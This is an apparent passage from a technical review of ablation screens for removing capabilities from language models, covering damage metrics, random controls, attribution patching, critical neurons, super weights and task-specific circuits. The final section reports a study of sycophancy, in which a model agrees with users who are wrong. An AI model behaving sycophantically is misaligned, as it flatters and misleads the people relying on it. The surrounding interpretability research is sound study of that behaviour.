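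### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is easy to understand but misses many of an ablation's effects. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 addition questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. It scored 99.5 per cent on a copying task, where an ablation could make it much less confident without changing any answers. Tasks are also hard to compare when their starting scores differ. Gemma 2 2B Instruct got 57 per cent on Li and Subramani's true-or-false logic questions, so an ablation that reduced it to guessing would lower its score by only seven points. On name completion it started at 100 per cent, so its score could fall much further.

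The main alternatives use the model's confidence. One is the *log-probability* of the correct answer, which is the negative of the loss. Another is the *logit margin*, which is the correct answer's logit (the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Both measures can change even when the model's answer does not. Plain probability is less suitable because the same change in a logit can have very different effects on it, depending on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40. In a test of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit margin.

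Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit margin most because it ignores components that raise the right and wrong answers equally. In a removal screen, this is a weakness. Suppose one component makes the model answer with a name, whichever name it is. Ablating it could ruin the answers but leave the margin between "Mary" and "John" unchanged. The right answer's log-probability would fall, so log-probability is the better main measure for finding shared components. Accuracy is still useful at the end, when the developer needs to know whether the model can do the task.

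Changes in log-probability also need a common scale, because an answer with many tokens can lose more log-probability than an answer with one. A simple solution is to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the effects of ablating random components on the same task.

### Comparing with random components

Removing almost any large set of components does some harm, so the damage from a chosen set needs a baseline. Li and Subramani ablate a matched random control, drawn from outside the circuit, and define the circuit's *necessity* as

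$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy under control ablation} - \text{accuracy under circuit ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a model scores 80 per cent intact, 72 per cent after the control ablation and 20 per cent after the circuit ablation, the necessity is (72 − 20)/80 = 0.65.

The control has to match the circuit in the types of component as well as their number. MLP blocks are only 4 per cent of the 700 components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41 per cent of a circuit. A random set matched only by number would consist almost entirely of attention heads and would usually do too little harm. Matching by type can be difficult when a circuit contains most of the model's MLP blocks. Under one method of finding circuits, more than 93 per cent of the components in the Gemma 2 circuits were MLP blocks, and those models have only 26 MLP blocks each, which leaves few outside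 the circuit to draw from.

The effect of ablating random heads also depends on their layer, and one random draw isn't enough to measure it. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes a test in which ablating selected heads, mostly in the first layer of OLMo, reduced accuracy on naming the next item in a sequence by 80.5 points. A single random control suggested that this drop was twice as large as the drop from ablating random heads. Across ten controls, however, ablating random heads reduced accuracy by an average of 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1, so the ratio was only 1.4. In another test, with heads spread over five later layers of Pythia, ablating random heads did not reduce accuracy.

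Once the screen has measured every head separately, adding controls takes almost no computation. Huang averaged the measured effects of 1,000 random sets of five heads, and of 1,000 sets matched by layer, without running the model again. The selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on new prompts, against 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. This showed that the selected heads mattered for copying, but not that they were specific to it. Their extra effect on copying over arithmetic, compared with that of random heads, had a p-value of 0.078, and of 0.274 in a larger repeat.

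Selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another, as Huang did, is especially important in a large screen. Testing 700 components on six tasks involves 4,200 comparisons, so many effects will look significant by chance. The largest measured effects will also tend to be overestimates, because random error helped make them the largest.

### Gradient estimates as a first pass

*Attribution patching* estimates the effect of replacing every component without replacing any of them. It uses the *gradient*, which is how quickly the chosen measure $L$ changes as a component's output begins to change. Multiplying this by the full change in output gives the estimate

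$$\hat{\Delta}_c = (a'_c - a_c)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_c},$$

where $a_c$ is the component's normal output and $a'_c$ is its replacement. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many components there are.

The estimate assumes that the effect keeps growing at its initial rate, which is often false. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the head's input altogether may change the answer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, a technique called *integrated gradients*. They developed it for connections between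 components. In the version for whole components that Li and Subramani used, the estimate is

$$\hat{\Delta}^{\,\text{IG}}_c = (a'_c - a_c)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the original and altered prompts. Both groups used $m = 5$.

These estimates are accurate enough to shortlist components, but not to draw final conclusions about them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak relationship between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined 14 combinations of model and task and found that the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7 to 69 per cent of the spread of the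 true effects. Integrated gradients, calculated separately for each head, reduced the error from 18 to 3 per cent for name completion in GPT-2, but only from 69 to 64 per cent for recalling facts in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to how later layers respond to the change, not to the component itself. One head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. Different attribution methods also select different circuits.

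Missed components are the most serious problem for capability removal. If the estimate misses a component's role in arithmetic, the component may look specific to chemistry. Besides nearly fixed attention, Kramár and colleagues found a second cause of missed components. A component's direct effect on the answer may oppose its effect through later components, and a small error in estimating either one can make the estimated total almost zero. They recommend actually patching components in order of their estimated effects, then patching random groups of the rest to see how large any missed effect could be. A developer should also ablate every candidate for removal on every task in the panel, including tasks where its estimated effect is close to zero.

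Real measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports a GPT-2 example in which four components accounted for 80 per cent of the error and each component's error was similar from prompt to prompt. On a factual recall task in two larger models, corrections learned from a few measured prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent.

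### What the screen costs

With 200 prompts for each of six tasks, ablating every head and MLP block separately takes

$$700 \times 6 \times 200 = 840{,}000$$

forward passes, plus 1,200 for the intact model. A forward pass needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 3.2 billion parameters and prompts of 100 tokens, the screen comes to about $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, or an hour and a half on a graphics processor that manages 100 trillion a second. Tasks that require long written answers cost more.

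There is little reason to rely on gradient estimates alone when screening only the 700 heads and blocks. Screening all 229,376 neurons by real ablation, however, would take 275 million passes, or about 20 days on the same processor, while attribution patching needs 3,600 passes for the same prompts. Testing the 1,000 most promising neurons by real ablation would then add 1.2 million passes. Testing every pair of the 700 heads and blocks would take about 350 times as many passes as testing them one at a time.

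Bair and colleagues reduce the computation in another way. They ablate random groups of heads and use regression to work out which heads explain the drops in accuracy. This took up to 50 times fewer evaluations than testing heads one by one. The method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up, and it treats interactions between heads as noise, so it is unsuitable for finding backup components, whose effects don't add up.

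### Counterparts of a genetic screen

Some safeguards from genetics are easy to apply to language models. Matched random controls serve much the same purpose as guides that target nonessential genes. Trying several replacement values is like using several guides per gene, because a result that holds for all of them is less likely to be a side effect of one. Partial ablation could serve as a weaker dose.

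A useful replicate needs new prompts, because running the same ablation on the same prompts again gives the same result. When Huang repeated three whole experiments, the result files matched exactly. Huang also ranked all 144 heads on each half of the prompts separately, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.974. This suggests that the measurement is reliable, but it doesn't show whether the ranking holds for other tasks or models.

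Results from separately trained models are harder to combine than results from different cell lines. A gene is the same gene in every human cell line, but the fifth head of layer 3 may do different things in two copies of a model trained from different random starting weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes six small models with the same design and task. Each relied on a different small set of heads, which were in the first layer in one model and in layers 6 and 7 in another. A developer therefore has to screen the model that will lose the capability, rather than look up its shared components in a general list.

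Reference sets are usually unavailable. GPT-2's name-completion circuit provides some components known to matter, but only for one task in one old model. Components known not to matter are harder to find. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, and found that most contributed little. But some of those heads may have been backups, so it isn't safe to treat them all as nonessential. Without reference sets, an ablation screen can test whether a component matters more than random ones do, but it can't estimate what share of the essential components it has missed.

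## Finding components that the whole model depends on

A developer can first use an ablation screen to find the components the model needs to write sensible text, and mark them as ones that must stay untouched. These components are the closest counterpart to core-essential genes. Researchers have found them in many real models, but mostly while studying how models break or how to compress them. None of the studies in this section tested whether protecting these components makes capability removal safer.

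Most of this work measures damage by *perplexity*, which comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the actual next tokens of an ordinary text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $x_t$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

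### Critical neurons

*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* describes a search for the smallest set of neurons whose removal breaks a model. The paper uses "neuron" broadly, apparently for a single output of any weight matrix. The method adds random noise to the token vectors of one short text 100 times and ranks the neurons by how much the noise changes their activity. It then sets the top-ranked neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on until perplexity has risen at least tenfold.

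The search found a set in each of the 21 models, which have between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Thirteen neurons or fewer were enough in 18 of the models, and three were enough in Qwen2.5-72B. The severity of the collapse varied widely. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$ in Gemma-7B and from 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B. In Qwen2.5-32B, which needed the most neurons (45), it rose only from 7 to 101.

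Three of the largest models scored zero on seven tests after losing their critical neurons. The tests included multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would earn some marks, so the zero scores mean the models were no longer giving readable answers. Llama-3.3-70B responded to simple factual questions with rows of backslashes.

Most critical neurons are in the first and last layers, in the *down projection*, the matrix through which an MLP block writes to the residual stream. Zeroing attention neurons does much less damage. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing four critical neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to about 387,000, while zeroing the 1,000 top-ranked attention neurons raised it only to 14.8.

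The choice of text hardly affects which neurons the search finds if the text has at least about ten tokens. In Llama-3.3-70B, the search found 10 to 39 neurons with shorter texts, but always the same seven with longer ones. In another 70-billion-parameter model, it found the same three neurons for 16 inputs that varied in kind and language. A screen for critical neurons therefore needs few prompts, unlike a screen for neurons that serve a particular task.

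The collapse is also sudden. The researchers zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in two small models. The table gives the highest perplexity for each number of neurons zeroed.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Any three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

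Ablating neurons one at a time, or in pairs, would make all four look harmless. This resembles synthetic lethality in genetics, except that it takes four losses instead of two. Partial ablation can also miss critical neurons. Halving the output of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but cutting their output to 30 per cent of its original level raised perplexity to 2,194.

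Rankings that take less compute did not find these neurons. In three large models, zeroing up to 1,000 neurons ranked by the size of their activity or gradient did only modest damage. Developers should therefore be wary of relying on gradient estimates at this step.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Critical neurons may be part of a mechanism that other researchers have studied in more detail. In most language models, a few tokens have enormous values in a few *channels*, the individual numbers that make up a token's vector. These values are called *massive activations*. The same tokens are often *attention sinks*, which means that many attention heads attend heavily to them regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists the first token of a text, punctuation, and words with little meaning, such as "the" and "of",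 among the sinks. It reports massive activations even in models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the two phenomena arise. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block of the second layer adds the extreme values to the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the values remain until a block near the end cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. The first token reliably receives these extreme values because it can attend only to itself, so the attention block transforms it in the same way in every text. In seven models, more than 98 per cent of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

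The MLP block can produce such large values because each of its neurons multiplies two numbers, both computed from the incoming vector. Suppose channel $i$ of that vector has a large positive value $x$. Both numbers then grow in proportion to $x$, and their product grows with its square. The block's output approaches

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,g_j>0} g_j u_j d_j,$$

where $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the two weights that connect channel $i$ to neuron $j$, and $d_j$ is the vector of weights through which that neuron writes to the stream.

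Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, derived this formula and found that a single input channel controls the effect in each of six models. In Llama-3.2-1B it is channel 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that channel and less than 2 in every other. The block's output can reach about 400. When they tested the block with random vectors, massive activations appeared if they moved the largest value into channel 894, but not if they moved it into either of two other channels. One neuron out of 8,192 accounts for almost the entire sum. They also corrected part of the earlier explanation, which relied on an approximation that holds reasonably well in only one of the six models.

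Before each block, the model normalises every token's vector, dividing it by its overall size. Suppose a vector has 4,096 channels with values of about 1, except for one massive activation of 1,000. Normalisation shrinks the ordinary values to about a sixteenth of their usual size, so the vector is nearly the same whichever token it came from. Each attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, even when no earlier token is relevant, and it can learn to detect this vector and put the excess there. Removing the source of the massive activation therefore disturbs heads throughout the model.

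A component can be essential to one trained model without being essential to language modelling. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch with different designs. Adding an extra normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8, but the attention sinks remained. Other changes removed most of the sinks with little effect on perplexity.

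### Single influential weights

Some models collapse when a single weight is removed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found such a weight in the down projection of Llama-7B's third layer. Setting it to zero raised perplexity from 5.7 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on seven tests from 70 to 35 per cent. Zeroing 7,000 other weights, including some larger ones, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

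To find these *super weights*, the experimenter runs one text through the model and looks for extreme values in the input and output of each down projection. In Llama-7B, the spikes were in input channel 7,003 and output channel 3,968, and the super weight is the one that connects them. The super weight produces a massive activation, but that activation explains only part of its importance. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight and restored the activation, the model regained about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy.

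Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, retested the claim. Zeroing between one and six previously identified weights wrecked all five models they tried. In five other models, zeroing the two weights of largest magnitude had no measurable effect. This second test shows only that magnitude is a bad way to choose the weights, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the phenomenon isn't universal. Zeroing four critical neurons does cause collapse in one of the unaffected models, Llama-3.2-1B, so that model may depend on a small group of weights without depending on any single one.

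Retraining such weights can also damage the model, which matters because many unlearning methods work by training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 large weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy on school science questions fell from 61 to 26 per cent, about chance level. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections, accuracy rose from 61 to 64 per cent.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, score each weight's importance by combining its value with its gradient. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* studies models with many parallel MLP blocks, called experts, that use only a few of them for each token. It finds that a very small number of experts are crucial.

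### Telling collapse from the loss of one capability

A large rise in perplexity on text unrelated to the target capability is the clearest sign that a model has collapsed and not just lost that capability. A tenfold rise is a reasonable threshold for finding critical neurons but far too high for deciding what to protect, since most users would notice a much smaller rise.

A model can keep much of its multiple-choice score after losing the ability to write a sentence. Removing two super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024, but the model still answered 60.5 per cent of the science questions correctly, down from 73.3 per cent. The test only required it to give the correct answer a higher probability than the other three.

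Perplexity can also be misleading. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30 per cent of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by magnitude. The resulting model had a perplexity of 74.6, compared with 140.1 when attention heads were removed at random, so it appeared less damaged. But it systematically preferred the wrong name on the name-completion task and was right only 17.7 per cent of the time. All 26 heads in the circuit for this task remained, but the contributions of the heads that supply the name had changed sign.

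The model's output provides further evidence. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how often the output repeated the same sequence of four tokens. Removing layer 2 of a Qwen model increased repetition and sharply lowered task scores, as one would expect in a general collapse. Removing certain layers of the Qwen and Llama models ruined performance in mathematics and programming, but the text stayed largely fluent. Removing layer 24 of Mistral greatly increased repetition without lowering scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it began repeating itself.

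Questions with short answers help to distinguish a loss of arithmetic ability from a loss of the ability to write out a long solution. Shrestha and colleagues asked 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, so the model had lost some arithmetic ability.

Random controls can also include components that the whole model depends on. *Achilles' Heel* reports that zeroing 1,000 random neurons in one MLP matrix type of Llama-3.2-1B gave an average perplexity of 113 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191. A few draws probably included very influential neurons. If a matched random control contains such neurons, a harmful ablation may look no worse than chance. Developers should therefore exclude known model-wide components before drawing controls.

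### Symptoms after different lesions

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* classifies the outputs of damaged models in more detail, using methods from the study of *aphasia*, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In five models of about one billion parameters, the researchers zeroed 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of one weight matrix in one layer at a time. They tested four kinds of attention matrix and three kinds of feed-forward (MLP) matrix. These 2,528 lesions produced 112,426 scored outputs, some of them repeats.

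Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each output with the Text Aphasia Battery, marking each of 21 symptoms as present or absent. The symptoms include unclear meaning, invented words, missing function words, false starts, getting stuck on a phrase and drifting off topic. After one lesion, a model asked to describe a boy pushing a girl kept repeating "The boy is pushing the girl". After another, a model wrote little except "the".

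Attention and feed-forward lesions did about equal damage. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8 per cent of outputs after attention lesions and 59.4 per cent after feed-forward lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more reliably. In matched comparisons, unclear meaning was 2.7 percentage points more common after feed-forward lesions, and off-topic and formulaic text were also more common. The researchers associate attention lesions with problems of fluency and word form, but their matched comparison found more false starts, a fluency symptom, after feed-forward lesions. These differences are too small to identify the damaged part of a model from a single output.

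Problems with grammar and meaning were most common after damage to early layers, and lesions beyond about 70 per cent of the model's depth had almost no effect on average. The last layers still aren't safe to remove, because they contain some critical neurons. In larger models with 7 billion parameters, targeted tests found no detectable symptoms after damage to a single layer. That can't be true of every layer in every such model, because damaging one weight is enough to wreck Mistral-7B.

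Symptoms also depend on how the model generates text. Repetition loops appeared in 43 per cent of the lesioned models' outputs, but the models in the main experiment always generated the most likely next token, which encourages loops. In a Gemma model with damaged feed-forward gate matrices, the loops disappeared when the researchers sampled tokens and penalised repetition. A repetition rate is therefore useful only when compared with the intact model's rate under the same settings.

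### Components that pass the test

A component that passes this test may still be unsafe to remove, because it may belong to a group that the model needs, as each of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B does. Zeroing components cumulatively can reveal such a group, but only if the ranking puts its members near the top. The group it finds may also include neurons that don't matter, so the 45 neurons found in Qwen2.5-32B may not all be necessary. Testing every possible group is infeasible, because even 700 heads and MLP blocks can form almost 10 billion sets of four.

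A component may also serve many tasks without being needed for fluent text. The layers whose removal impaired both mathematics and programming are an example, and Llama-3.2-3B has MLP blocks that several tasks share. Removing such a component to eliminate a model's chemistry ability could also eliminate its ability to do arithmetic, even if its perplexity on novels barely changed.

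## Measuring whether a component serves one task or many

To find out whether mathematics, translation and chemistry all depend on a component, researchers ablate it, or the whole circuit it belongs to, and compare the damage across tasks. They also compare which components different tasks rely on.

### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani defined the *specificity gap*, which compares what a task loses when its own circuit goes with what it loses when other tasks' circuits go. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the experimenter ablates task $B$'s circuit. With $n$ tasks, the gap for task $A$ is

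$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means that the task depends no more on its own circuit than on any other task's circuit. The figures below are invented and give losses in percentage points.

| Circuit ablated | Loss on chemistry | Loss on arithmetic | Loss on translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 60 | 50 | 5 |
| Arithmetic | 20 | 55 | 5 |
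| Translation | 10 | 15 | 40 |

The gap for chemistry, calculated from the chemistry column, is 60 − (20 + 10)/2 = 45 points, so chemistry depends much more on its own circuit than on the others. But a developer who plans to remove that circuit also needs the chemistry row, which shows arithmetic losing 50 points. The gap calculated from the row is only 60 − (50 + 5)/2 = 32.5 points. The two gaps can differ for any one task, but their averages over all tasks are always equal (34.2 points here) because both calculations subtract the same six off-diagonal losses. A model's average gap is therefore a fair guide to collateral damage, even though the gap for a single task may not be. Either figure can also hide severe damage to one closely related task, so a developer should look at the worst loss as well as the mean.

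Researchers can also compare two circuits without ablating anything. The *Jaccard index* is the number of components that the circuits have in common, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number of distinct components in the two combined. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits of 60 and 50 components that share 30 have 80 distinct components, so their index is 30/80, or 0.375. Two random circuits that each contained a tenth of a model's components would have an index of about 0.05.

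The same comparison splits the two circuits into a *shared core* (the 30 common components) and two *exclusive sets* (the 30 and 20 components that belong to only one circuit). Ablating each group separately shows where the damage comes from. If a model has components that serve only chemistry, they should be in chemistry's exclusive set.

### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani made these measurements on base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and on Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, completing a sentence with the right name, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones.

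They counted a component as part of a task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10 per cent on at least half of 1,000 examples, and they measured the damage on 200 others. They did this with two estimation methods, integrated gradients and *relevance patching*. Relevance patching replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that keeps the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

| Unit | Estimation method | Gap, zero ablation (points) | Gap, mean ablation (points) | Median share of an example's circuit that recurs |
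|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

Under both estimation methods and both replacement values, only the neuron circuits were clearly specific to their task, but they were also the ones that hardly recurred.

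The gap under relevance patching averaged 5.4 points, but it was about 13 points in both Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 in the other three. Removing these circuits also did little more harm than removing matched random controls. Their average necessity was 0.11, compared with 0.56 under integrated gradients. The small gap may therefore be partly due to relevance patching failing to find the components that matter.

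Neither unit is suited to removing a capability. Removing a circuit of heads and blocks would damage other tasks about as much as the target, and removing a neuron circuit might leave the capability working on questions that depend on other neurons. In the extreme case, name completion, ablating the neuron circuit did not lower accuracy at all. A follow-up test with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across name-completion examples left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each example's own most important features cut the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example.

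Ablating even the specific circuits harmed other tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 per cent of its accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's neuron circuit still removed 26 to 31 per cent of its accuracy on these four tasks. Larger circuits were less specific. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30 per cent of neurons for each example instead of the top 10 per cent, the average gap fell to 18.1 points under integrated gradients and 14.8 under relevance patching.

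The results apply to fairly simple behaviour in small models. None of the tasks required a long answer or several steps of work, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters.

### How much the circuits overlap

Overlap between circuits explains most of this pattern. With integrated gradients, circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For neuron circuits, the index never exceeded 0.19 except between the two sets of science questions, where it was 0.35 to 0.56. Those two sets come from the same benchmark.

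Some of the overlap arises because the units are large. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit contained about 22 of them. Any two sets of 22 must share at least 18 blocks, whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, the circuits for true-or-false logic and name completion were identical. Unit size can't be the whole explanation, because the gap under integrated gradients was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, where circuits contained a smaller proportion of the blocks.

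The estimation method affected the circuits more than the task did. For the same task, the circuits of heads and blocks found by integrated gradients and relevance patching had an average index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for two different tasks under integrated gradients. For neurons, the two methods' circuits had an index of 0.16. Whether a component appears in "the chemistry circuit" therefore depends heavily on the estimation method.

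These findings also weaken an older interpretation of circuit reuse. In 2024, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Medium shared 78 per cent of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Other researchers found shared parts among tasks that continue a sequence and among tasks that edit strings of text. These studies took such overlap as a sign that the tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani point out that this conclusion is justified only after checking that unrelated tasks don't use the same parts. In their experiments, circuits for addition and school science overlapped too.

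### Shared cores and exclusive sets

Li and Subramani tested the parts of each pair of circuits separately, using a stricter rule that required a component to rank in the top 10 per cent in all 1,000 examples. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating a task's exclusive set generally harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. For logic, name completion and the colour questions, ablating the exclusive set harmed its own task little more than ablating random components did.

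Addition was the exception. Removing its exclusive set cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. This is the study's clearest sign that heads and whole MLP blocks can be specific to one task, although most developers would still find the loss on other tasks too large.

Li and Subramani suggest that the other exclusive components are either errors of the estimation method or parts that help with the task but can't support it alone. The strict rule may also explain them, because a component selected in all 1,000 examples of one task and 999 examples of another would count as exclusive to the first. "Exclusive" therefore means only that a component missed the threshold on the other task, whether narrowly or widely. Any method that subtracts one task's list from another's has the same weakness.

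In Llama-3.2-3B, under the original rule, 17 of the 700 heads and MLP blocks belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's total, and three were attention heads. One of the heads is an attention sink. Another, in layer 15, sends 74 per cent of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9 per cent of the model's heads. It attends to the digits in addition problems, the words "true" and "false" in logic problems, and the names in name completion. The third head divides its attention between the start of the text and the prompt, where it favours the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

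Nobody has worked out what the 14 blocks contribute to each task. All six tasks may need the same computations from them, or each may use different neurons inside the same blocks. The low overlap between the neuron circuits favours the second explanation. However, the important neurons also varied widely within each task, which would keep the overlap between tasks low under either explanation.

### Neurons for particular languages

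The neurons that a multilingual model uses for each language are a natural place to look for specific parts. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for such neurons in LLaMA2-7B for English, Chinese and Vietnamese. They traced the model's predictions back to individual MLP neurons to estimate each one's contribution. They then chose neurons whose contributions were mostly small but occasionally very large in one language, and which did not show this pattern in the others. They set the chosen neurons to zero and tested the model in all three languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

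| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| Random set, matched to the Chinese one | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |

*LangSpec-F1*, Le and Li's measure of specificity, is the harmonic mean of the target language's share of the damage and the proportion of its original accuracy that it lost. It compares the target with the worst-hit other language, whereas the specificity gap uses an average. Removing the Vietnamese set lowered accuracy by 14.9 points in Vietnamese and 10.6 in English, the worst-hit other language. The target's share of the damage is 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, and the proportion of accuracy lost is 14.9/37.2 = 0.40. The LangSpec-F1 is therefore 0.47.

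Le and Li call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive", and "non-exclusive" is the more important part of that description. All three tests have four answer options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. Disabling the Vietnamese set reduced Vietnamese accuracy to the level of guessing, but it also removed about half of the English accuracy above that level. Disabling the English set removed about half of the above-guessing accuracy in English and about three quarters in Vietnamese. The Chinese set was less specific than random neurons. The tests also differ in content, since the Vietnamese one measures reading comprehension while the English and Chinese ones are exams on many subjects.

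The pattern changed on open-ended questions, which another language model marked out of ten. The Vietnamese set lowered the English score from 3.2 to 2.1, but the Vietnamese score, already close to the minimum, fell only from 1.9 to 1.7. The same neurons were more selective in the chat version of the model, where they lowered the Vietnamese score from 7.0 to 4.9 and the English score only from 8.0 to 7.9, though the Chinese score also fell from 6.8 to 5.5. Whether a set of neurons appears specific can therefore depend on the test and on how well the model already does in each language.

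Le and Li also zeroed neurons chosen by LAPE, an older method that selects neurons active mainly in one language. This made almost no difference, and Vietnamese accuracy even rose slightly when they zeroed the Vietnamese set. Selective activity is therefore poor evidence that a task depends on a neuron.

### Sycophancy and lying

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) asked whether a model has separate machinery for different kinds of sycophancy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 descriptions of social pressure and instructed it to play a person who agrees in order to keep the peace, win favour or avoid conflict. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity told the three kinds apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

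The attention heads behind the three kinds of agreement were much less distinct than their representations. Jain and colleagues ablated each of 96 heads in six layers and measured the change in the model's predictions. Ablating 26 of the heads had a selectively larger effect when the model was agreeing to keep the peace. No head was selective for either of the other two kinds, which relied on heads that all three used. The most important peace-keeping heads, ablated together, accounted for less than 5 per cent of their layer's effect. A model can therefore represent two behaviours differently while computing them with largely the same parts, so a classifier that separates the behaviours doesn't show that a developer could remove one alone.

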